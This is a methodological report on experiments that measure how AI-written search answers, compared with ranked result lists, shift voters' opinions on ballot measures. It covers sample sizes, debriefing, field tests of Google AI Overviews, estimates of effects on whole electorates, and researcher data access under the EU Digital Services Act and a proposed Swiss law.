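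If the group that read nothing averages 51, the answer moved people up by 5 points or down by 3, depending on which way it leaned. The list moved them up by 4 or down by 2.

Testing only the pages for lowering the age, and comparing 56 with 55, would not separate the effect of the lean from a general effect of written answers. Suppose written answers also make readers 3 points more favourable to any reform, whichever way the answer leans, perhaps because a confident summary makes change sound manageable. The averages for the answer would then be 59 and 51. The two-group experiment would show a difference of 4 points, 3 of which have nothing to do with the lean. In the four-group design, the gap between the two answer averages is still 8 points and the format effect is still 2.

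### How many readers

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at 5% significance. This means that if the effect is as large as they assume, they have an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no effect, they have a 5% chance of reporting one by mistake. For a comparison between two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

The format effect depends on four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance of the estimate. Each of the four groups therefore needs about 31.4 / *d*² readers.

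| Effect to detect (*d*) | People per group, comparing two groups | People per group, format effect | Total for the format effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

Xu and colleagues planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.20 from adding a summary to a page. With groups of that size, they could detect a format effect only if it were about 0.28 or larger.

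Small studies that report no difference between formats are weak evidence that the formats have the same effect. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as whether to ban bottled water, with either a search engine or a chatbot. About a third of each group changed their attitude (32.3% with search and 33.7% with the chatbot). But the 95% interval for the difference (chatbot minus search) runs from roughly −12 to +15 percentage points, so the chatbot could have changed many more or many fewer people's attitudes than search. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a moderate effect on learning (*d* = 0.5).

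A small study can also mislead when it finds a statistically significant effect. With 100 people in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the format effect is 4 points. An estimate has to reach 7.8 points to be significant, nearly four times the true effect in the example. Researchers can guard against both mistakes by deciding in advance how large a format effect would matter, then reporting whether their confidence interval rules out an effect that large.

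### Topics and participants

An effect is easier to find on an unfamiliar topic, such as the Australian election in Epstein's experiments, but it is probably larger than it would be on a well-known issue. On a familiar issue, people may already have heard every argument on the page, so a finding of no effect may reflect the topic more than the format. Yu and colleagues suspect that people had little left to learn about the long-debated topics in their study.

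Sharma and colleagues wanted topics that were controversial, well known enough for most people to have a view, and complex enough for a search to be useful. A real ballot measure that few voters have studied would meet these conditions. Adding a familiar issue to the same experiment would show how much the effect shrinks when readers know more about the topic.

Selecting undecided people has a similar advantage and drawback. Suppose the format effect is 0.20 among undecided voters, who make up a quarter of the electorate, and 0.05 among everyone else. The average effect across the electorate is then 0.0875. An experiment on undecided voters would need 785 people per group, while one on the whole electorate would need about 4,100. Researchers who can run only the smaller study should say that its result applies to undecided voters. Those who recruit from the whole electorate should ask participants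 how settled their views are before showing them anything.

Where participants live matters too. Yu and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, an online panel, without limiting the study to one country. To their surprise, 70% of the participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and 87% of the whole sample had at least a bachelor's degree. For a study of a ballot measure, researchers should set quotas so that the sample matches the voters who will decide it.

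### Free or forced reading

Researchers can require people to read the material or let them treat it as they would at home. Xu and colleagues ran one study in which participants couldn't open any results and a later one with clickable results. Sharma and colleagues let people choose their own queries but required at least three.

When people are free to choose, the format affects how much they read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post over 38 days in October and November 2024. Everyone searched the same archive, but some readers also got an AI answer above the list of articles. Those readers searched 29% more often and opened 18% fewer articles per search.

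The experiment didn't measure opinions, and it counted an answer as read once it appeared on the screen. Still, it shows that two groups with access to the same pages can end up reading quite different material. Lee and colleagues call for experiments that hold the queries and source articles fixed.

Free reading is better for predicting what happens when a search engine replaces its list with an answer, because changes in reading are part of that effect. Forced reading is better for testing whether prose persuades more than a list when people give both their full attention. In either case, researchers should keep people who skipped the material in the analysis. People who skip a 200-word answer may differ from those who skip a list of ten links, so removing them would leave groups that are no longer comparable.

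### Asking for opinions beforehand

Asking for people's opinions both before and after they read removes much of the noise, because researchers can allow for where each person started. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no sign in six experiments that asking beforehand changed the results, and recommended doing it whenever possible. For an effect of 0.20, asking beforehand cuts the number of people needed by 40% to 80%, depending on how strongly the two sets of answers are correlated.

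Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) checked this with 13,163 US adults in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* and found that asking for people's opinions beforehand slightly reduces the measured effect. People who have just stated an opinion seem to change it less, perhaps because they want to be consistent. In three of the experiments, each person saw only one version of the material, as in the four-group design, and the researchers ran each of these on three samples. In all nine comparisons, the estimated effect was smaller when people had answered the question beforehand. The median reduction was about a quarter, though most of the differences weren't significant individually.

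How much asking the question early helps depends on the correlation *r* between the answers before and after, since the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, the 3,140 people per group become 1,130. If asking early also shrinks the format effect by a quarter, from 0.10 to 0.075, the number rises to about 2,010, still well below 3,140. With the same smaller effect and a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 3,570, more than without the early question. The early question is therefore more useful for issues on which people have stable opinions. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that these savings also assume that asking early doesn't reduce the number of participants.

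A more ambitious way to save money is to show everyone both formats, one after the other. The risk is carryover, meaning that the first text changes how people respond to the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that when researchers combine both rounds, the estimate is off by half of any difference in carryover between the two orders:

combined estimate = true effect + (difference in carryover) / 2

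If carryover differs by 2 points between people who saw the list first and people who saw the answer first, the estimate is off by 1 point. Researchers often test for carryover and combine the rounds if they find none, but the test has little statistical power. When Liu and Zhang added a difference of 0.20 on a three-point scale to real data, the test did not detect it.

Liu and Zhang still endorse the design if researchers can argue that carryover is equal and report how unequal it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Equal carryover is hard to defend for two texts about the same ballot measure, because readers already know the arguments when they reach the second text. Researchers can still analyze the first round alone, since it is a valid experiment by itself.

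### Guessing the purpose

Participants who are asked for their opinion before and after reading some text can work out what the researchers are interested in. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) warns that they may assume the researchers expect them to change their minds.

If this pushes everyone equally towards whatever they read, both gaps grow by the same amount and the format effect stays the same. The format effect could change if the lean is easier to spot in one format. In Epstein's experiments, about 5% of people who heard one slanted voice answer noticed the lean, compared with a quarter or more of those who saw an unmasked list.

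Asking about several unrelated issues helps hide the one being studied. At the end, researchers can ask people what they thought the study was about and compare the share of correct guesses in each group. Removing those who guessed correctly could make the groups different, as could removing people who skip the reading.

### Measuring opinions again later

An effect that lasts ten minutes may not matter in an election, so researchers should ask participants again after a week or a month. If the format effect starts at a *d* of 0.10 and half of it remains after a month, detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting the initial effect, or 12,560 per group. If 70% of participants return, the study has to start with about 17,900 per group.

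A smaller follow-up can still show how long the influence of the answers themselves lasts. In the invented example, the gap between the two leaning answers is 8 points, a *d* of 0.40. If half of that gap remains at the follow-up, about 390 people in each group are enough to detect it.

Participants who return may also differ from those who drop out. Researchers should check whether more people dropped out of one group than another, and whether those who left started with different opinions from those who stayed.

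### Learning and persuasion

A reader may come to support lowering the voting age to 16 because they learned that turnout is good among 16-year-olds in countries where they can vote, or because the written answer called the opposing view timid. An opinion scale shows the same change in both cases, so researchers need a separate measure of what people learned.

Yu and colleagues had participants list arguments for and against a proposal before and after their research. They had planned to subtract the first count from the second, but most people didn't repeat the arguments they had already listed, so the subtraction meant little. They counted new arguments instead and found an average of 2.77 with the chatbot and 2.58 with search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also scored how well people justified their positions. Other researchers would do well to try out such measures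 on a small sample first.

In the four-group design, participants could take a short quiz on facts from both sets of pages. If people who read a leaning answer did no better on the quiz than people who read nothing, but their opinions moved by 5 points, the facts in the quiz are unlikely to explain the shift. If they did better, learning could explain the shift, but the quiz wouldn't prove it, because people who pay more attention may both learn more and be easier to persuade. A stronger test would compare two answers that give the same facts in different words.

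Learning can also be one-sided. Someone who learns five true facts in favour of a measure and none against it is better informed than before, but the choice of facts has still steered them.

### Ethics near an election

Experiments on a live ballot measure could change real votes. Equal numbers of people read material for each side, so the total effect on the result should be close to zero, but that does little to help a person who votes differently because of a text that researchers deliberately slanted.

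Researchers usually debrief participants who have read slanted or inaccurate material. Sharma and colleagues explained the purpose of their study before people left and gave them links to balanced articles. Xu and colleagues debriefed participants whose material had contained factual errors. In the four-group design, every version is slanted even if every sentence is true, so the debriefing needs to tell each reader which way their version leaned and what it left out.

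Immediate debriefing conflicts with a delayed follow-up, because it will probably weaken the effect researchers want to measure a month later. They can avoid this by using a ballot measure that their participants won't vote on, such as one from another state. If they need one that participants will vote on, they should finish the follow-up and debriefing before early voting begins. It also helps to warn participants in the consent form that some of the material may be one-sided, without telling them which side it favours.

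### Changing what people see on Google

Laboratory experiments can't show what happens when people search for their own reasons. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a field experiment that altered Google's real results pages. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks and could change a page as it loaded.

The experiment ran in January and February 2026, and each participant took part for two weeks. All lived in the United States and used Chrome on a desktop computer. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 3,710 people began the screening survey. After checks on eligibility, browsing history and data quality, 1,065 remained, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

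| Group | People | What the extension did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 396 | Left Google as it was |
| Overviews hidden | 374 | Removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up |
| AI Mode | 295 | Sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode |

In searches that triggered an overview, people clicked through to other websites an average of 0.62 times when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 times when it didn't, so overviews cut these clicks by 39.8%. They also raised the share of searches without any such click by 34.5%, from 0.54 to 0.73. (An earlier draft put these changes at 38% and 33%.) In searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

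The 40% figure applies only to the roughly 41% of searches that triggered an overview. Across all searches, the earlier draft's averages imply a reduction of about 19%.

People in both groups gave Google almost identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. The ratings cover two weeks of searching as a whole, so overviews may still have helped with particular questions. The ratings also don't measure whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs.

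Many participants in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or used another one to get the ordinary results page back, and the researchers counted both as dropping out. On a five-point scale, those who stayed rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the control group did. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left, so the true gap may be larger. Because of the dropout, Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory. The control and hidden groups had similar dropout rates, and over 95% of people in both either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

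### Adding opinion questions

The study's registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists clicks, scrolling, time on pages and views about search, but not political opinions. Adding them would be fairly simple because participants completed one survey before the experiment and another after it, and both could include questions on a few ballot measures.

The extension could also show people questions while they use it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an extension that reordered posts on X also placed a question in the feed, which people answered on a slider from 0 to 100. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to building such extensions without a platform's cooperation.

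Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, combined weekly questions with three surveys during and after the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their browser extension changed the posts people saw on three social media platforms. Survey responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 in January. The changes to the posts reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment that asked for opinions only once, at the end, would need about 17,400 people per group to detect an effect that small.

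Another problem for a search experiment is that most searches have nothing to do with politics. People in Agarwal and Sen's control group made about 98 searches each over the two weeks. If 4% of those were political and 7.5% of the political ones triggered an overview, as in the American audit of trending queries, the average participant would see about 0.3 political overviews during the study. Clicks are much easier to study because each person supplies dozens of searches. Agarwal and Sen calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

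One solution is to ask all participants to look up the same ballot measure in their own browsers and then give their opinion of it. The extension would show the overview to one group and hide it from the other. With groups the size of Agarwal and Sen's, the study could detect an effect of about 0.20. Participants would see a real results page, though their searches would no longer be spontaneous.

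Saving each overview before hiding it would also help. Some overviews may push readers towards a measure and others away from it, so the average effect could be zero even if each one is influential. With the text saved for both groups, researchers could sort the overviews by which side they favour and compare people who saw one with people who had a similar one hidden.

This would measure the effect of adding a real overview to a real list, but not the effect of format, because the list may lean differently from the overview. To measure the format effect, the extension would have to insert answers written by the researchers and reorder the results to match. Participants would then read a deliberately slanted text that appeared to come from Google, which would be much harder to justify than hiding the overview box.

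The extension would also miss searches on phones and in chatbot apps, and it couldn't record how anyone voted. American voter files show who cast a ballot but not for whom, so researchers would have to rely on what participants told them.

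## Estimating the effect on a whole electorate

Even a good experiment measures an answer's effect only on people who read it. Many voters never ask the question, and some of those who do will have returned to their old opinion by polling day. Epstein and Robertson tried to account for some of this in their 2015 paper on ranked results, and the dispute about their method applies to written answers too.

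### The winning-margin formula

Epstein and Robertson estimated *W*, the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn in a race between two candidates:

*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP

where *i* is the share of voters with internet access and *u* is the share of those voters who are undecided. In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the vote manipulation power (VMP) is 25%, so *W* is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%.

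An electorate of 1,000 would then have 80 undecided voters with internet access. If they start evenly divided, 40 support each candidate. A VMP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's 40 votes to 50 and leaves the rival with 30. Ten people change sides, and each changes the margin by two votes, so the favoured candidate leads by 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate.

The formula's assumptions are harder to defend than its arithmetic. The formula holds only if every undecided voter with internet access sees a biased ranking, every ranking favours the same candidate, and the shift is as large as in the laboratory and lasts until people vote.

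Epstein and Robertson argue that a VMP of at least 20% should be fairly easy to achieve in real elections. If the VMP is instead the 10.6% they measured in India, *W* in the example falls to about 0.8%. That would still have been enough to overturn the Australian election they used in their other experiments, which had a winning margin of 0.24%.

### Objections to the leap

Epstein also argued in Politico that Google could flip upwards of 25% of national elections worldwide. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung replied in *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (The Daily Beast, 2015). All 60 comparisons in the five experiments went in the predicted direction, and Gelman and Fung, who had expected noisy data and a few lucky results, accepted that the laboratory effect was strong and consistent.

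Gelman and Fung didn't accept that Epstein's experiment showed much about elections. Participants may have assumed that they were supposed to update their opinions after searching. The slant was also much stronger than in a real search, since people had to reach the fourth or fifth page to find anything strongly in favour of the other candidate. Participants also answered straight after seeing a single source in isolation. Gelman and Fung objected most to Epstein's claim that the impact of biased rankings over weeks or months "would undoubtedly be larger".

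They also thought a 20% shift among voters was implausible on its face, though in a two-way race the VMP figure is about twice the shift in percentage points.

In the think-tank commentary *No, Algorithms Do Not Hijack Elections*, Joshua New adds that voters also hear from television, newspapers and other people. He cites a survey in which 88% of US adults got news directly from news organisations and 51% from search engines. The survey predates AI summaries, but voters still hear from competing sources.

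Epstein and Robertson anticipated some of these objections in their 2015 paper. They conceded that the effect might be temporary, but argued that voters in a real campaign would see biased rankings repeatedly. Their group's later experiments on repeated searches only partly support this, because each additional search had less effect. Epstein and Robertson also argued that candidates can answer a rival's advertisement but not a search ranking, because one company controls it. Candidates can't answer the ranking itself, but they can still reach the same voters in other ways.

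Evidence from real elections suggests that a slanted source can matter even when it has competitors. Epstein and Robertson cite a 2007 study by DellaVigna and Kaplan of Fox News's entry into new television markets. The channel seems to have moved between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates, and less in markets with more competition. Epstein and Robertson call this small compared with the effect of search rankings. But in their own example, a 2% margin, only 1% of voters would have to change sides, which is not very far from the Fox News estimate.

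Epstein's later claims are much harder to support. In 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, or 1.9% of the roughly 137 million cast. In his group's own experiment on Clinton and Trump, one biased search raised support for the favoured candidate by about 7 percentage points among undecided people. At that rate, more than a quarter of all voters would have had to be undecided, see results as slanted as the experiment's and keep their new preference until polling day. Three searches each would lower the required share to about 18% of voters.

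Epstein also testified that Google could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024 if nobody monitored it. Even if that estimate were correct, it wouldn't show that Google shifted votes.

### A fuller chain

A better estimate for written answers multiplies five terms:

change in support = share of voters who ask × share of questions that get a written answer × net lean × shift per reader × share of the shift that lasts

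Net lean is 1 if every answer favours one side as strongly as the answers in the experiment did, 0 if the leans cancel out, and −1 if every answer favours the other side. The shift per reader is the percentage-point rise in the share of readers who support the first side.

Suppose that voters are about to decide on a ballot measure. All of these values are assumptions:

- 20% of voters ask a search engine or chatbot about the measure.
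- 50% of their questions get a written answer.
- Every answer leans towards Yes, so the net lean is 1.
- Reading an answer raises support for Yes by 5 points.
- 40% of that shift lasts until polling day.

The result is

0.20 × 0.50 × 1 × 5 × 0.40 = 0.2 percentage points

In an electorate of a million, 200,000 people ask and 100,000 read an answer. The answers raise the number of Yes supporters by 5,000, of whom 2,000 still support Yes on polling day. If those 2,000 would otherwise have voted No, the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 points.

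A change of that size rarely decides a vote. In June 2026, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to keep the country's population below 10 million by 55% to 45%. The Yes side needed about 5 more points, 25 times the 0.2 points estimated by this chain. However, a shift of 0.2 points from one side to the other changes the margin by 0.4 points, which is more than the Australian margin of 0.24%.

Epstein and Robertson's formula is a special case of the same chain. It assumes that all undecided voters with internet access see the biased material, that all of it favours one candidate, and that the whole shift lasts. If these voters are 8% of the electorate and their support for the favoured candidate rises by 12.5 points, the candidate gains 1 point of support overall, or a 2% margin. If only half of them searched and 40% of the shift lasted, the margin would be 0.4%.

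### Which term matters most

The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Term | Starting value | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask | 20% | 8% | 0.08 points | 60% | 0.60 points |
| Questions that get a written answer | 50% | 7.5% | 0.03 points | 80% | 0.32 points |
| Net lean | 1 | −1 | −0.20 points | 1 | 0.20 points |
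| Shift per reader | 5 points | 1 point | 0.04 points | 10 points | 0.40 points |
| Share that lasts | 40% | 15% | 0.08 points | 100% | 0.50 points |

Evidence supports some of these values. The 8% is Pew's October figure for chatbot use, and the 60% is close to the share of voters in another poll who expected to use Google. The 7.5% is the activation rate for trending political searches in the US. The 80% comes from Bing in the first days of a Swiss audit that Corinna Hertweck describes in *Restricted (Over)view*. About 15% of the effect of persuasive AI conversations remained after five to ten months, but someone who reads an answer on the way to the polling station may forget nothing. The range for the shift per reader is a guess, because experiments on search answers have mostly measured opinions, not votes.

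Net lean is the most important uncertainty because it is the only one of the five terms that can change which side gains or reduce the effect to zero. If 60% of the answers people read favour Yes and 40% favour No equally strongly, the net lean is 0.2 and the effect is 0.04 points.

If every answer still leans towards Yes, setting the other four terms to their low values gives an effect of less than 0.001 points, and setting them all to their high values gives 4.8 points. Neither result is likely, since every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. If we treat each range as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale and assume that the errors are independent, the combined interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.6 points. The activation rate and the shift per reader each account for roughly 30% of that uncertainty, and the other two terms for about 20% each.

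The calculation also multiplies averages, which is accurate only if the quantities are uncorrelated. People who look up a ballot measure may be easier to persuade than those who don't, so the shift per reader has to be measured among people who would have looked it up on their own.

### What the chain leaves out

**Rival information.** The chain compares seeing an AI-written answer with seeing no answer, but someone who didn't get one would usually have read the ranked results. If those results would have moved the same person 4 points in the same direction, the written answer adds 1 point, and the effect on the electorate falls from 0.2 points to 0.04. News reports and campaign advertising could reduce the shift further, or strengthen it if they lean the same way.

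Many voters ask more than one question. Even with an activation rate of 7.5%, someone who asks ten questions has a 54% chance of seeing at least one written answer, if the chances are independent. Each extra answer probably adds less to the effect, so multiplying the effect of one answer by the number seen would overstate the total.

In an election with separate districts, AI-written answers can affect local results even if they have no net lean nationally. If answers favoured one party in marginal seats and the other in safe seats, the national vote might stay the same while seats changed hands.

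A large net lean across all users is more likely when one provider serves most of them. Suppose ten providers have equal audiences and independent leans, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Many of the leans cancel out, so the average across all users has a standard deviation of about 6 points. With only two providers, one serving 80% of users and the other 20%, that standard deviation is 16.5 points. Google has more than 80% of the Swiss search market, according to Hertweck, so other search engines can do little to balance any lean in its answers. Market share doesn't indicate the direction of the lean.

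### Who holds the exposure data

The companies that run answer engines are best placed to know how many people ask a political question and what they see. An outside audit can estimate how often a question gets an AI-written answer, but not how often voters ask it.

Hertweck and colleagues at the Swiss branch of AlgorithmWatch faced this limit when they studied the 10-million initiative. From April to June 2026, they made 192,976 automated searches in five languages from Zurich and Bern. They used 456 search phrases, which combined names for the initiative with endings such as "summary", "pro" and "no", and ran them all on a regular schedule. About half of the Google searches returned an AI summary. Real voters presumably use some phrases far more than others, so the share of their searches that return a summary could be quite different. Correcting for this would require Google's search volumes.

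Data collection from outside can be fragile. Bing's rate fell from around 80% to almost nothing within days, and some searches returned unrelated pages in other languages. Hertweck suspects that Microsoft had detected the automated queries. Google's frequent layout changes also broke the program that extracted citations, but the researchers had saved the raw pages and could recover what was missing.

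Browser panels instead record the pages that volunteers see, including personalised results. Epstein reported having 2,742 voters in ten swing states in 2022, and more than 13,000 across all 50 states by December 2023. The previous section estimated that each person sees 0.3 political overviews every two weeks. At that rate, 13,000 people would see about 3,900 in that time, spread over every contest in the country, so there could be few for any one contest. People who agree to monitoring may also search differently from everyone else.

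Researchers can also ask volunteers to download their search or chatbot histories from a company and donate them, usually after removing anything private. Researchers have used donated Google histories to study how people searched before a Swiss referendum. This method can work even after a campaign has ended. An exported chatbot conversation contains both the questions and the answers, but a search history may list only the queries.

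### Access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of this information. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The companies that run these services must give researchers access to data, and must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including risks to elections.

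The main answer engines now fall under these rules, though not always completely:

- **Google Search and Bing** have been on the list since April 2023, when the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023) announced the first designations. The Commission has indicated that AI models can come under the Act when a company builds them into a designated service, as reported in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. That reading would cover AI Overviews.
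- **ChatGPT** joined them on 31 August 2026 as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to do so, according to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. Its new duties don't apply until January 2027.

ChatGPT can answer with or without searching the web, which complicates its status under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties cover its search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. It is unsettled whether they also cover ordinary chat. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting chat as one. Researchers' access to data could depend on whether ChatGPT searched before answering, which a voter may not notice.

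Article 40 of the Act provides two kinds of access. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask for data that is already public on a service's interface. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, as the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) set out. Researchers at non-profit groups can qualify. This access could help researchers collect answers on a large scale, but public pages don't show how many people saw each answer.

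Article 40(4) covers internal data, so it is the provision that could supply the data missing from the estimate. Researchers must be affiliated with a research institution, and national regulators vet their applications. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, gives personalised recommendation histories as an example of what researchers could request. For an election study, the most useful data would be daily counts of political queries by region, the share that received an AI-written answer, and the text of those answers, none of which requires users' names.

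The process opened in October 2025 and has been slow so far. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, a Commission official told Brandstätter (2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that none had obtained data. To help later applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected request in *If at first you don’t succeed*.

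AlgorithmWatch was among the first to apply for vetted access, and *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes its request for Google's data on how overviews affect traffic to other websites. In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the group was already using its access for this investigation, but they don't report what data it had received. Traffic data would help show whether people read beyond the overview, but not which side the overview favored or whether it changed anyone's vote.

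Enforcement has gone further for public data. The Commission found that the social network X had broken Article 40(12) by delaying reviews, setting tight quotas and blocking independent access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that, under this decision, platforms can't ban scraping by contract or refuse researchers because of their location. In a separate case against X, a court confirmed that researchers can sue for public data in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X’s Data*. Article 40(12) also applies to search engines.

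The Act covers risks within the EU, so it offers little help to someone studying an American ballot measure, who would still depend mainly on panels, donated histories and the companies' cooperation.

### AlgorithmWatch CH's demands

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, is preparing its own law on communication platforms and search engines. The consultation began on 29 October 2025, according to Kunz in *Federal Council launches consultation on the Federal Act on Communication Platforms*. The draft would require the largest services to give authorities and researchers access to their data, according to BAKOM, the federal communications office.

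AlgorithmWatch CH and three other Swiss organisations support the law but want it to go further. Their joint statement of January 2026, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Gemeinsam für konstruktive digitale Räume* (2026), makes three demands that bear directly on answer engines:

- The law should cover generative AI inside search engines and platforms, such as Google's AI Mode and Grok on X.
- Companies should have to reduce the risks they identify. The draft only requires them to assess those risks, so a company could report that its service threatened the free formation of opinion and then do nothing about it.
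- The law should secure access to data for civil society as well as researchers, and make that access simpler.

After its audit of the 10-million initiative, AlgorithmWatch CH repeated the demand that the law cover generative AI. Hertweck warns that the law could otherwise leave out an increasingly central part of search. If the right of access covered ranked results but not the summaries above them, researchers could learn how many people searched for an initiative but not how many had read an AI-written answer about it.
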